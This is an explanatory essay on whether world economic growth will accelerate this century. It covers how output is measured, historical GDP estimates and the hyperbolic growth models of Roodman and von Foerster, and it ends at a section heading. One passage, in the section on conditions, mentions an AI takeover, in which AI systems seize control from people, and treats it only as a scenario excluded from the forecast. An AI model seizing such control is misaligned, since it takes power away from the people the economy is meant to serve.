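# Will real world economic growth accelerate this century?

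## What exactly is the question?

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the quantity of goods and services that people produce. Economists measure it worldwide with gross world product (GWP), the value of all final goods and services produced in a year. A loaf of bread is a final good, but the flour the baker bought is not, because the price of the loaf already includes it. GWP has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, fast enough to double every 20 to 30 years, but it grew far more slowly for most of earlier history. People disagree about whether growth will speed up again before 2100, largely because some expect AI to take over most human work, while others doubt that it will, or that growth would change much if it did.

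Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, described two ways to read the history of economic growth. In the standard story, income per person in the richest countries, which has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, continues to grow at a similar rate until 2100, perhaps somewhat slower or modestly faster. In the explosive growth story, growth has sped up enormously over the last 10,000 years and continues to accelerate until the world economy is growing by more than 30% a year. Davidson found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible. Because these outcomes are so far apart, the answer depends heavily on what exactly is being measured.

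### Real output and the deflator

A companion post for general readers by Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Davidson worked, explains two ways to calculate GWP. One is to multiply the number of people by their average income, and the other is to add up the value of everything sold. The totals roughly agree because the money one person spends on a haircut becomes someone else's income.

The sum can rise because people make more things or better things, but also merely because prices went up, and nobody is better supplied for that. Output at the prices of the day is nominal output. Real output is what remains once statisticians have taken out the price changes, and the price index they use for the purpose is the deflator:

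$$1 + \text{real growth} = \frac{1 + \text{nominal growth}}{1 + \text{growth of the deflator}}$$

Recent data from China include an example in each direction. *China's Third-Quarter GDP Growth Edges Up to 4.5%* (Yu, 2026) reports that real output in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.5% higher than a year earlier, while nominal output was 6% higher, with much of the difference due to higher prices for energy and AI-related goods. The deflator had therefore risen by about 1.4%. Official figures for the first nine months are consistent with this. Output was 107.11 trillion yuan, 5.7 trillion more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026), so nominal growth was about 5.6%, while real growth was 4.6%.

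China's real growth in 2025 was 5.0%, but its nominal growth was only 4% because prices fell for a third straight year, according to Business Standard's *Export surge helps China hit 2025 growth goal despite weak consumption* (2026). The nominal figure therefore understated real growth by a fifth.

The falling-price case matters more for AI. If the price of computing halves and people buy twice as much of it, they spend the same amount, so nominal output doesn't change even though they have twice the computing. If machines came to do most human work, the same might happen with many goods, and price indexes are imperfect for goods that are new or getting cheaper very fast.

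A real growth figure is also only as accurate as the deflator used to calculate it. *In China, official 2025 GDP figure aligns with target* (2026), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, gives an alternative estimate of China's 2025 real growth that is about one percentage point below the official figure. Combined with official nominal growth of 4%, this estimate would mean that prices across the economy hardly fell.

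### Adding up the countries

In June 2026 the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) forecast that the world economy would grow by 2.5% that year. In December the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, forecast 3.2%, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). More than half of that gap does not come from differences in their forecasts for individual countries.

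To add China's output to Germany's, we have to convert both into one currency. We can use market exchange rates or purchasing power parity (PPP), the exchange rate at which the same basket of goods would cost the same in both places. *Purchasing Power Parity* (Callen 2018) gives the example of a hamburger that costs £2 in London and $4 in New York, which implies a PPP rate of two dollars to the pound, whatever the market rate is. Haircuts, rents and other things that aren't traded internationally tend to be cheaper in poorer countries, so market rates understate how much those countries produce. For many of them, Callen found, the two rates differ by a factor of two to four.

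PPP therefore gives poorer countries more weight in the world total. OECD (2024) calculates that, at PPP, China made up 18.4% of world output in 2023, the United States 15.4% and India 7.2%. Poorer countries also tend to grow faster. The World Bank's June forecast for 2026 was 3.6% growth in emerging and developing economies and 1.5% in advanced economies. Giving more weight to the faster group raises the world average, though no country has grown any faster.

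The World Bank publishes the figure both ways, and with PPP weights its 2.5% becomes 2.9%. That accounts for 0.4 of the 0.7-point difference. The rest seems to arise because the forecasts were made at different times. According to Jiji Press' *OECD Lowers 2026 Global Economic Growth to 2.8 Pct*, the OECD's June forecast was 2.8%, almost the same as the World Bank's PPP figure that month. The OECD raised its forecast later in the year, after a better third quarter than it had expected and a boom in AI investment.

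The World Bank's *Annex 4F Productivity measurement* recommends market rates for studying trade and finance, because people trade at those rates, and PPP for studying living standards. PPP relies on price surveys that are infrequent and leave out some countries, but it seems the more natural choice for a question about how much the world produces. The greater risk is mixing the two, because comparing a past decade at market rates with a future one at PPP could show a false acceleration of nearly half a percentage point.

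### What the growth rates amount to

Growth compounds, so rates that look close together end up far apart.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.6 times | 4.4 times |
| 5% | 14 years | 2.1 times | 11 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 117 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | about 500,000 times |

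To illustrate the bottom row, the Open Philanthropy post describes some historical changes at ten times their actual speed. The electrification of Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. Getting from the first commercial mobile phone in 1983, which cost about $10,000 and allowed half an hour of talk, to 3.5 billion smartphone users would have taken four years. Some fields, such as fundamental physics, could continue at their present pace if enough others moved faster.

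These rates are for total output (GWP), which is what this question is about. Total growth is roughly population growth plus growth in output per person. If the population shrinks by 0.5% a year while output per person grows by 2.5%, total output grows by 2%. So if the population starts shrinking, GWP growth could slow even while incomes keep rising at the same pace. Davidson's standard story is about output per person at the "frontier", meaning the countries with the most advanced technology. World output has grown faster than that because the population was rising and poorer countries were catching up.

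### Three different ways to answer yes

The most modest claim is that growth will exceed that of recent decades, which is a low and falling bar. Potential growth, the fastest pace an economy can sustain without raising inflation, was 3.6% a year worldwide in the 2000s and 2.8% in the 2010s, and is heading for about 2.2% in the 2020s, according to the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026). In January 2026 the World Bank expected the 2020s to be the weakest decade for world growth since the 1960s, according to Freight News' *Global economy to grow 2.6% in 2026*. A return to the pace of the 2000s would therefore be an acceleration compared with growth since 2010, though the world has grown that fast before.

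A harder test is comparison with the decades after 1945, when world output grew by roughly 5% a year, the fastest pace it has ever sustained. Some countries have grown faster, such as China, which averaged 10% a year from 1997 to 2007 in the OECD's figures. But China was largely adopting techniques that other countries had already worked out, which the world as a whole cannot do.

Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year. This threshold, about ten times the present rate, is a convention. A world economy growing by 10% a year would double about every seven years. That would be the most dramatic economic event in history, but it would not count as explosive. People who argue about whether AI will "transform growth" sometimes mean 4% and sometimes 30%. The World Bank calls its most optimistic AI scenario transformative. In that scenario, the 2030s would be the strongest decade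 for growth since the 1970s, which would easily meet the modest definition of acceleration but fall far short of explosive growth.

For each of these claims, how long the rate lasts also matters. World output grew by 6.4% in 2021 in the OECD's figures, faster than the postwar average, but this was a rebound from a 3.0% fall in 2020, and growth over the two years averaged about 1.6% a year. Average growth over a decade or so is a more sensible test than growth in a single year.

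Even a decade of faster growth can be temporary if it comes from a single improvement that takes ten years to spread. A technology that raises the economy's productivity by 10% once adds about one percentage point a year to growth over the ten years firms take to adopt it. Growth then returns to its earlier rate, though output stays permanently higher. Most American studies of AI and productivity assume a one-time gain of this kind, according to the World Bank.

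The difference between reaching a growth rate and sustaining it becomes very large at 30% a year. Fifteen years of such growth would multiply the economy by 51, and fifty years would multiply it by about half a million. Someone could therefore expect 30% growth to last fifteen years without expecting it to last fifty.

### If neither nuclear war nor an AI takeover intervenes

The question assumes that there is no large nuclear war and no AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people and keep it. A large nuclear war would destroy much of the world's capacity to produce. After an AI takeover, production might continue or even boom, but for purposes unrelated to what people want, so a GWP figure would not mean much. The question is therefore about an economy that still exists and still serves people, at least in principle. Even then, fast growth would not necessarily be good for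 them. The Open Philanthropy post points out that this would depend on the effects on human welfare and on the planet.

The question includes futures in which something slows or prevents faster growth. There could be a pandemic worse than the one in 2020. Birth rates may fall so far that the world runs short of workers and researchers. Governments may regulate AI heavily or agree to slow it down. The more likely these outcomes seem, the lower the estimate should be.

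The answer is therefore a forecast only for the case where the condition holds. If someone gives the condition an 80% chance of holding, and acceleration a 50% chance if it does, the chance of both is 40%.

Excluding takeovers also tilts the remaining futures towards those in which the AI most likely to speed up growth never arrived, because that AI is also the most capable of a takeover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI able to do nearly all human work has a 50% chance of arriving this century, and that 20% of the futures in which it arrives end in a takeover. It then arrives in 44% of the futures without a takeover, rather than 50%.

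### Three terms from growth theory

Economists reason about all this with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The usual inputs are labor and capital, the latter meaning machines, buildings and equipment. The commonest version is

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ capital, $L$ labor, and $\alpha$ the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, often put at about a third.

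The remaining letter, $A$, is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labor and capital. Economists can't observe it directly, so they calculate how much growth the extra labor and capital explain and attribute the rest to TFP. TFP therefore includes better technology and management, along with any errors in the data. If TFP grows by 0.8% a year, capital by 3% and labor by 0.6%, output grows by about 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 2.2%. World TFP growth was about 1.4% a year in the 2000s and 1.1% in the 2010s, and the World Bank expects about 0.8% in this decade. It attributes more than 40% of the slowdown in potential growth to that decline.

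Because $\alpha$ is less than 1, each additional machine adds less output than the one before. Doubling the capital while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 26%. The Open Philanthropy post gives the example of laptops. The first billion help a lot because they go to the workers who need them most, but after ten billion, another billion hardly matter because nobody is left to use them.

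The severity of this limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose machine work becomes half as expensive relative to human work. If σ is 1, as in the formula above, firms use twice as much machine work for each hour of human work, and the share of spending on each stays the same. If σ is 2, they use four times as much, and machines' share of spending rises. If σ is 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as much, and machines' share of spending falls.

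When σ, the elasticity of substitution between human and machine work, is below 1, both inputs are essential. For example, if σ is 0.5, the two inputs start out equally important, and human work stays fixed, output never exceeds twice its starting level, however much machine work grows. If σ is 1 or higher, output has no such ceiling.

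## Has world growth really accelerated over the long run?

The world economy grows far faster now than it did before 1800. It is much less certain that growth had already been speeding up for thousands of years before then. Since 1973, growth has been slower than in the decades just before. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) compiles GWP estimates from prehistory to 2019, in PPP dollars at 1990 prices. The growth rates and doubling times below are calculated from its estimates.

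| Period | GWP at start and end (billions of 1990 dollars) | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 1.6 to 2.0 | 0.005% | 15,000 years |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 2.0 to 78 | 0.07% | 950 years |
| 1–1000 | 78 to 120 | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 120 to 274 | 0.17% | 420 years |
| 1500–1700 | 274 to 397 | 0.19% | 370 years |
| 1700–1820 | 397 to 741 | 0.5% | 130 years |
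| 1820–1870 | 741 to 1,128 | 0.8% | 82 years |
| 1870–1913 | 1,128 to 2,767 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 2,767 to 5,318 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950–1973 | 5,318 to 16,009 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–2000 | 16,009 to 36,806 | 3.1% | 22 years |
| 2000–2019 | 36,806 to 73,640 | 3.7% | 19 years |

For most of this time, the economy grew mainly because the population did. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE, the population grew about 110-fold, from 4 million to 438 million, while average income rose by a little more than half. Even the faster growth of 1700 to 1820 was nearly all population growth.

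The growth rate of world output fell in some periods. Output grew by about 0.13% a year in the last thousand years BCE and a third as fast over the next thousand years. It also grew more slowly in the 17th century than in the 16th. Growth was slower from 1913 to 1950, a period with two world wars and a depression, than in the previous four decades.

### The peak after 1945

World growth was fastest from 1950 to 1973, peaking at 7.3% in 1964 in Roodman's table. After 1973 it fell to 3.1% a year. It recovered somewhat after 2000, when China and other poor countries were catching up, but has been lower again so far in the 2020s.

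Half a century is short compared with 12,000 years, but output grew 4.6-fold between 1973 and 2019, almost as large a multiple as between 1 CE and 1700. If growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger, that was enough expansion for it to do so, but growth did not speed up after 1973.

Slower population growth explains more than half of the decline in world economic growth. Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Growth in income per person slowed less, from 2.9% a year between 1950 and 1973 to 2.5% between 2000 and 2019.

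In the United States, which has been at or near the technological frontier for most of this time, growth has hardly accelerated. Income per person has grown by nearly 2% a year for some 150 years. Roodman's average since 1820 is a bit lower, at 1.7%, which is consistent with slower growth before about 1870. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, so total US output now grows more slowly than it once did.

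Countries that were catching up therefore contributed a good deal to the postwar peak. French income per person grew 4.0% a year from 1950 to 1973, while France was adopting techniques already in use elsewhere, but only 1.3% a year from 1973 to 2019.

### Which numbers are measurements

The GWP figure for 2019 is based on official statistics for population and average income. The figure for 10,000 BCE, $1.6 billion, is a guess of 4 million people multiplied by an assumed average income of $400 a year, which the economic historian Angus Maddison took as bare subsistence.

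Most work on historical incomes builds on Maddison's. Scholars in the Maddison Project have continued it since his death, and Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023* covers 169 countries. The scholars start from income levels in a recent year, converted at purchasing power parity, and work backwards using estimates of how fast each country grew. Roser, Ortiz-Ospina and Lippolis (2025) point out in *GDP per capita* that no country has official statistics that fully cover GDP before 1900. For earlier centuries, historians mostly infer income from wages and from the share of people living in towns. Tax records are good enough for a proper estimate in a few places and years, such as England in 1086, Tuscany in 1427 and Holland in 1514.

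Bolt and van Zanden, two of the historians who run the project, graded the data for eight world regions from 1 (official statistics) to 4 (guesses based on various proxies). For 1820, five regions get a 4 and none gets better than a 3. By 1870, Western Europe gets a 2. Every region gets a 1 from 1950 on, though Bolt and van Zanden warn that the figures for sub-Saharan Africa remain comparatively weak even then.

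The country data for years before 1820 have improved a great deal, from 158 observations in Maddison's original dataset to about 2,800 in the 2023 version. But the world totals for those years have not benefited from the added data. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, updated in July 2026, uses World Bank figures since 1990 and Maddison Project growth rates for 1820 to 1990. Before 1820, it still uses the growth rates in Maddison's own last dataset, from 2010.

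Maddison's figures go back only to 1 CE. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the only other serious attempt at a long-run world series is the economist Brad De Long's, which goes back to one million BCE. De Long described his method in a 1998 paper, now available as Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014). Well-fed farming populations can double every generation, yet the world's population grew by only 0.07% a year from 5000 BCE to 1345, so he reasoned that most people must have lived close to subsistence. To estimate incomes in dollars, he extended to the distant past a pattern from the 19th and early 20th centuries, when each extra percentage point of population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per person. He acknowledged that, "lacking data, we can make data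 up out of thin air".

De Long also multiplied modern incomes by four, because he estimated that three-quarters of what people now buy did not exist in 1800. Spread over two centuries, that adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. Roodman left out this adjustment because products had also been getting better and more varied before 1800, and he could not say by how much.

For dates before 1500 that Maddison did not cover, Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population. World income per person therefore falls slightly in his series between 1300 and 1400, because the Black Death reduced the population, although historians think the survivors in Europe became better off.

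The two methods disagree even on whether income per person rose or fell between 1 and 1000 CE. Maddison has it falling slightly, from $467 to $453, while De Long's method has it rising from $404 to $494.

Early incomes are either assumed or derived from population, so the early part of any GWP series is really a population series. Most authors take their population figures from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. They defended their early numbers by writing, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other published estimates rarely differ from theirs by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak reassurance because, as Roodman notes, demographers have largely copied and adjusted one another's figures.

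De Long mentions one exception, an estimate for 5000 BCE about eight times as high as the others. If it were right, output would have grown faster before 5000 BCE than in the five thousand years after, reversing the order of the growth rates in the first two rows of the table.

### Can the early data show a trend?

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that for most of history growth had sped up in proportion to the size of the human economy, because more people have more ideas. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) examined the evidence for this claim and found very little. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel also looked at archaeological datasets that economists had not used before, and the best-grounded ones fit the claim slightly poorly.

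Growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel argues that this could have been a one-time change from slow growth to fast, and that the data fit such a change at least as well as they fit a long acceleration. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, had already described history as a few long periods of steady growth, with output doubling roughly every 900 years under farming and every 15 under industry.

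The apparent acceleration before 1500 depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of output in 1 CE. In Roodman's series, output grew by 0.04% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.08% a year from then until 1500, so the rate seems to have doubled. But the error range he uses for 1 CE is plus or minus 75%. If output that year was 75% higher than his estimate, growth was about 0.045% a year in both periods and did not accelerate. If output was much lower than his estimate, growth accelerated more than the series suggests.

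The AI researcher Paul Christiano conceded most of this in a reply to Garfinkel's post. He agreed that the figures for 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, and that without them there is little to say about whether growth sped up between 10,000 BCE and 1500. He still thought continuous acceleration more likely, partly because a theory that gives each era its own growth rate has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong. He suspected that people take that theory seriously mainly because they grew up hearing about an agricultural and an industrial revolution. His other reason was that growth rates clearly kept rising after 1500, the period with the best data.

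In Christiano's view, the disputed millennia are also a smaller part of the evidence than their length suggests. If growth depends on the size of the economy, each period should be weighted by how much the economy grew, regardless of how long that took. By Roodman's figures, the economy grew about 170-fold from 10,000 BCE to 1500 and about 130-fold from 1500 to 2000, so the five well-documented centuries count for nearly as much as the eleven thousand years before them.

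The period after 1500 is hard to rely on because average world growth can speed up gradually even if each country's growth rate jumps only once. Suppose that countries grow by 0.2% a year before they industrialize and by 2% afterwards. The world grows by about 0.4% a year when industrialized countries produce a tenth of world output, and by 1.1% when they produce half. World growth keeps rising until every country has industrialized, then levels off at 2%. Something like this must have happened to some extent, since Britain industrialized long before China, and it would produce much the same smooth rise that Christiano has in mind.

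Roodman objected to Garfinkel's framing in a comment on the post. He argued that growth can accelerate without the growth rate rising in proportion to the size of the economy. If the rate only tripled each time the economy became ten times larger, growth would still be accelerating, with the same startling consequences if this continued. Evidence against Kremer's exact version therefore does not rule out weaker versions. But Roodman also found it quite plausible that growth had accelerated in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that the episodes are all in the past. He allowed that, with data this bad, his own statistics might not give more insight than an informal argument.

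The alternative Garfinkel found most likely was messier than a few clean jumps. In each earlier era, growth rose and fell in ways that are hard to characterize, below some rough ceiling set by the means people had. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, followed the exchange and leaned the other way. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he called the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

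Both sides regard the ancient figures as nearly useless. They still disagree, mostly about which theory to favor when the data can't distinguish between them.

### England from 1250 to 1860

Better data for the whole world before 1500 are unlikely to turn up. But England has usable records of wages and population from the 13th century onwards, and *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) uses them to work out when productivity started to rise.

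Wages alone can't settle this. In a farming economy with a fixed amount of land, wages rise when people die, because each survivor has more land to work with. The simplest version of their model is

$$W = (1-\alpha)\,A\left(\frac{Z}{L}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $W$ is the real wage, $A$ productivity, $Z$ the land, $L$ the number of workers, and $\alpha$ a measure of how much land matters in production (in the previous section the same letter stood for capital's share). If $\alpha$ were one half, for instance, halving the population would raise wages by 41% with no change in productivity. So once $\alpha$ is known, anyone can calculate what the wage should have been for a given population, and attribute the rest of its movement to productivity.

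The plague made it possible to estimate $\alpha$. The Black Death of 1348 and later outbreaks halved the English population for reasons unrelated to wages or technology, so the rise in wages that followed shows how strongly wages respond to the number of workers. A second method, which also models how population responded to wages, gave similar results.

Population and wages then moved in opposite directions for three centuries. Wages rose until about 1450, while the plagues continued, then fell as the population recovered. By 1630 England had almost exactly the same population and real wage as in 1300. If productivity had grown much in between, the same number of people would have earned more. After 1630, population and wages began to rise together.

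Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero from 1250 to 1590, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. The last rate is about 0.5% a year, less than the 0.8% that the World Bank expects for world TFP this decade. Output grew faster than productivity during the Industrial Revolution, partly because steam engines ran on coal. Producing energy had previously required a lot of land, for example to grow wood or feed horses. Once land mattered less, population growth lowered wages less. If the researchers leave this change out of their model, productivity appears to jump much more sharply around 1810.

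These results look more like a late start than the continuation of an ancient trend, which favors Garfinkel. But growth began two centuries before the factories and then sped up, so the results don't look like a single sudden jump either. The estimate of zero growth before then is also imprecise, and the study's margin of error includes the very slow growth that Kremer's figures imply for 1200 to 1500. For illustration, growth of 0.02% a year would have added only 7% over those 340 years, too little to detect in medieval wage records.

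Other researchers have reached different answers from English data. An earlier series by the historian Gregory Clark implies that productivity was no higher in the mid-19th century than in the 15th, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. Stephen Broadberry and coauthors estimated that British output per person grew slowly but steadily from about 1270. Since historians disagree about when growth began in one of the best-documented countries in the world, the timing for the world as a whole before 1500 is very uncertain.

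The study also casts some doubt on the assumption behind the ancient GWP figures that people always lived near subsistence. Population responded to higher wages so slowly that, after a plague, it took more than a century to recover half of the loss. A society that became more productive could therefore stay well above subsistence for several centuries before population growth brought incomes back down. The $400 a year in the early rows of the table may be a fair average over very long periods but badly wrong at any particular time.

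Still, no plausible error could overturn the contrast between the modern era and everything before it. If the world economy had grown by just 1% a year between 1 CE and 1820, it would have multiplied by more than 70 million. To reach Maddison's figure for 1820, it would have had to start at about $10,000, enough to keep 25 people alive, when the Roman Empire alone had tens of millions. Average growth before 1800 must therefore have been a small fraction of one percent a year, and growth of 3% is new. A smooth acceleration since the first farmers is one way to fit a few very uncertain estimates, but no similar argument supports it, and the English evidence counts mildly against it.

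## Do curves fitted to history predict another acceleration?

Several researchers have fitted single formulas to the long historical record and extended them forward. One formula gave an infinite world population in November 2026, and another gives an infinite world economy around 2047. Both results are impossible, but the formulas fit much of history fairly well, which leaves open whether they can help predict growth this century.

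### How growth can reach infinity on a fixed date

Under exponential growth, the growth rate stays the same however large the economy gets. Under hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with size:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = aY^{1+b}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $a$ is a constant, and $b$ measures how strongly growth responds to size. Dividing both sides by $Y$ gives the growth rate, $g = aY^{b}$. If $b$ is 0, growth is exponential. If $b$ is 0.5, an economy that becomes four times as large grows twice as fast.

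The easiest way to see where this leads is to follow $Y^{-b}$, which shrinks as the economy grows:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,Y^{-b} = -b\,Y^{-b-1}\cdot aY^{1+b} = -ab$$

So $Y^{-b}$ falls in a straight line and reaches zero after $Y_0^{-b}/(ab)$ years, where $Y_0$ is output today. At that moment $Y$ is infinite. Because today's growth rate is $g_0 = aY_0^{b}$, the waiting time simplifies to

$$T = \frac{1}{b\,g_0}$$

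With $b$ = 0.5 and growth of 3% a year, $T$ is 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or 67 years. The first doubling takes 19.5 years, the second 13.8 and the third 9.8. Each takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 67 years.

Most of the acceleration comes late. In this example, growth reaches 10% a year after 47 years and 30% after 60, when the economy is 100 times its present size. The formula therefore doesn't have to hold until infinity to produce explosive growth. The date at which it reaches infinity is sensitive to the inputs. If growth today is 2% instead of 3%, that date is 100 years away, and if growth is 3% but $b$ is 0.25 instead of 0.5, it is 133 years away.

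### The doomsday forecast of 1960

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, applied this equation to world population. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, but they argued that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might get better at overcoming natural hazards. They fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found that $b$ was about 1. The fitted curve reached infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that they picked Friday, November 13 as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

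The forecast looked robust. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that, using the population figures of their own day, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. The table compares their formula with the actual population, using Roodman's figures up to 2019 and one from Hektoen International for March 2026.

| Year | Formula (billions of people) | Actual (billions) |
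|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 25 | 7.6 |
| March 2026 | about 270 | 8.3 |

The formula worked for more than 30 years after publication and then failed completely. Population growth had already dropped below the rate the formula required by the mid-1970s, but population had been ahead of the formula until then, so it took almost 20 more years to fall behind. A curve can therefore keep matching a quantity's level long after it stops matching its growth rate.

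Cohen attributes the failure to people choosing to have fewer children, which the equation did not allow for. The United Nations now expects population to peak at 10.3 billion by the mid-2080s. Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe his own forecast. The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), reads the article as an argument that humanity should deliberately lower its birth rate.

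Even the historical data did not determine the date of the blow-up very well. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a web article with an interactive version of the model, a curve with a different exponent that blows up around 2100 also fits reasonably well. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko fitted population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was exponential at first and became hyperbolic only around 1700. Population is plainly not going to follow his hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2030.

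### Roodman's model

Roodman applied the same idea to GWP and added chance:

$$dY = \left(sY^{1+B} + \delta Y\right)dt + \sigma\sqrt{Y\cdot Y^{1+B}}\;dW$$

The first term is hyperbolic growth, with $s$ and $B$ in place of $a$ and $b$. The second, with $\delta$ below zero, allows for lost knowledge and worn-out equipment. In the last term, $dW$ is a random nudge at every instant, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the nudges. A plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy and therefore how fast it grows afterwards, so early accidents matter a great deal. Roodman ran twenty simulated histories from 10,000 BCE. In one, the economy had exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it still had not by 5000 CE.

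He fitted the equation to the GWP series described in the previous section, giving the oldest figures about a third the weight of modern ones. After 1950 he used roughly one figure per decade, because an economy often rebounds after a bad year, which could hide the long-run pattern. The best estimate of $B$ was 0.55, which means the growth rate doubles each time the economy becomes 3.5 times as large. Starting from GWP in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

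In the model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>. That is more certainty than anyone should have about the economy. The calculation accounts for the randomness of history, but it treats the best estimates of the model's parameters as exact and leaves out the possibility that the equation is wrong.

Errors in the ancient data have little effect on the predicted date. When Roodman lowered all the GWP figures in proportion to their uncertainty, the median moved to 2050, and when he raised them, it moved to 2043. The choice of data matters more. Extending the data back to a million BCE, or using every year since 1950, gives medians between 2041 and 2073. Fitting the model to population alone gives 2175, and fitting it to income per person gives 2028, although GWP is the product of the two.

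Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories that the model simulates from 10,000 BCE. This is only limited support for the model, since there is only one real history and Roodman chose the model's numbers to match it. In a harder test, he fitted the model only to the data before a given date and compared its predictions with the next GWP figure. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four figures from 1990 onwards were all low in the predicted range. The model's predictions were therefore generally too low for the industrial revolution and too high for recent decades, when growth was steady.

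Roodman doesn't believe the dates either. He takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and supports this with an example. An economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises fourfold to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36.

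In standard growth models, technology and labor grow at fixed rates whatever the economy does, which rules out this result. Once Roodman let output affect every input, steady growth became nearly impossible, and his simulated economies either grew explosively or declined. When he added natural resources that production uses up, an economy that had been heading for explosive growth collapsed instead. He thinks GWP might someday spike or plunge, and that AI is the most likely cause of a spike.

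That claim is much weaker than a predicted date, and easier to defend. But it depends mainly on the assumption that more output leads to more of every input, including people and ideas. The fit to GWP doesn't test that assumption directly.

### Why the dates are probably too early

Davidson, who was Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, studied the model while writing his own report on explosive growth and decided not to rely on its dates. One reason is that the equation calculates growth only from the size of the economy, not from its recent growth rate. The last column below is calculated from Roodman's preferred estimates.

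| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth the equation implies at the start of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 6.0% |

By 2019 the equation implied growth of about 7% a year, twice the actual rate. Yet the economy had grown from its 1950 level to its 2019 level in 69 years, less than the roughly 83 years the equation implies without random shocks. The postwar boom had put the world economy well ahead of the curve, just as population was ahead of von Foerster's curve until the curve caught up.

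The gap between 3.5% and 7% changes the forecast a lot, because in a hyperbolic model the first doublings of the growth rate take the longest. In Roodman's model, one of those slow doublings is already complete. Davidson adjusted the model so that growth in 2020 was 3.5%, the average of the previous 20 years, and the median date for growth of 30% a year moved from 2043 to about 2075. When he started it from 2%, the rate in the most advanced economies, the date moved to 2110 or later.

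Davidson did not claim that the adjusted versions were better, since they would overcorrect if recent growth has been unusually slow. Of the two starting points, 3.5% seems fairer for a model of the whole world, though it is somewhat higher than the World Bank and OECD forecasts for 2026.

The model's predicted date for infinite output also gets later as more data is added. The median date is 2031 when the model is fitted to data up to 2000, and 2047 when it is fitted to data up to 2019. Anyone who relied on the model in recent decades would have expected an acceleration that did not come.

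Davidson's other main objection is that an important cause of past acceleration stopped operating around 1880. In his view, more output had supported more people, who then had more ideas. Then birth rates began to fall even as incomes rose. AI might restore this feedback in another form, because a richer economy could build more AI systems to do research. But Roodman's model cannot predict when that would happen, because it treats the feedback as if it had never stopped. Davidson concluded that the model is useful for showing that growth could accelerate dramatically, but not very informative beyond that.

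### Hanson's growth modes

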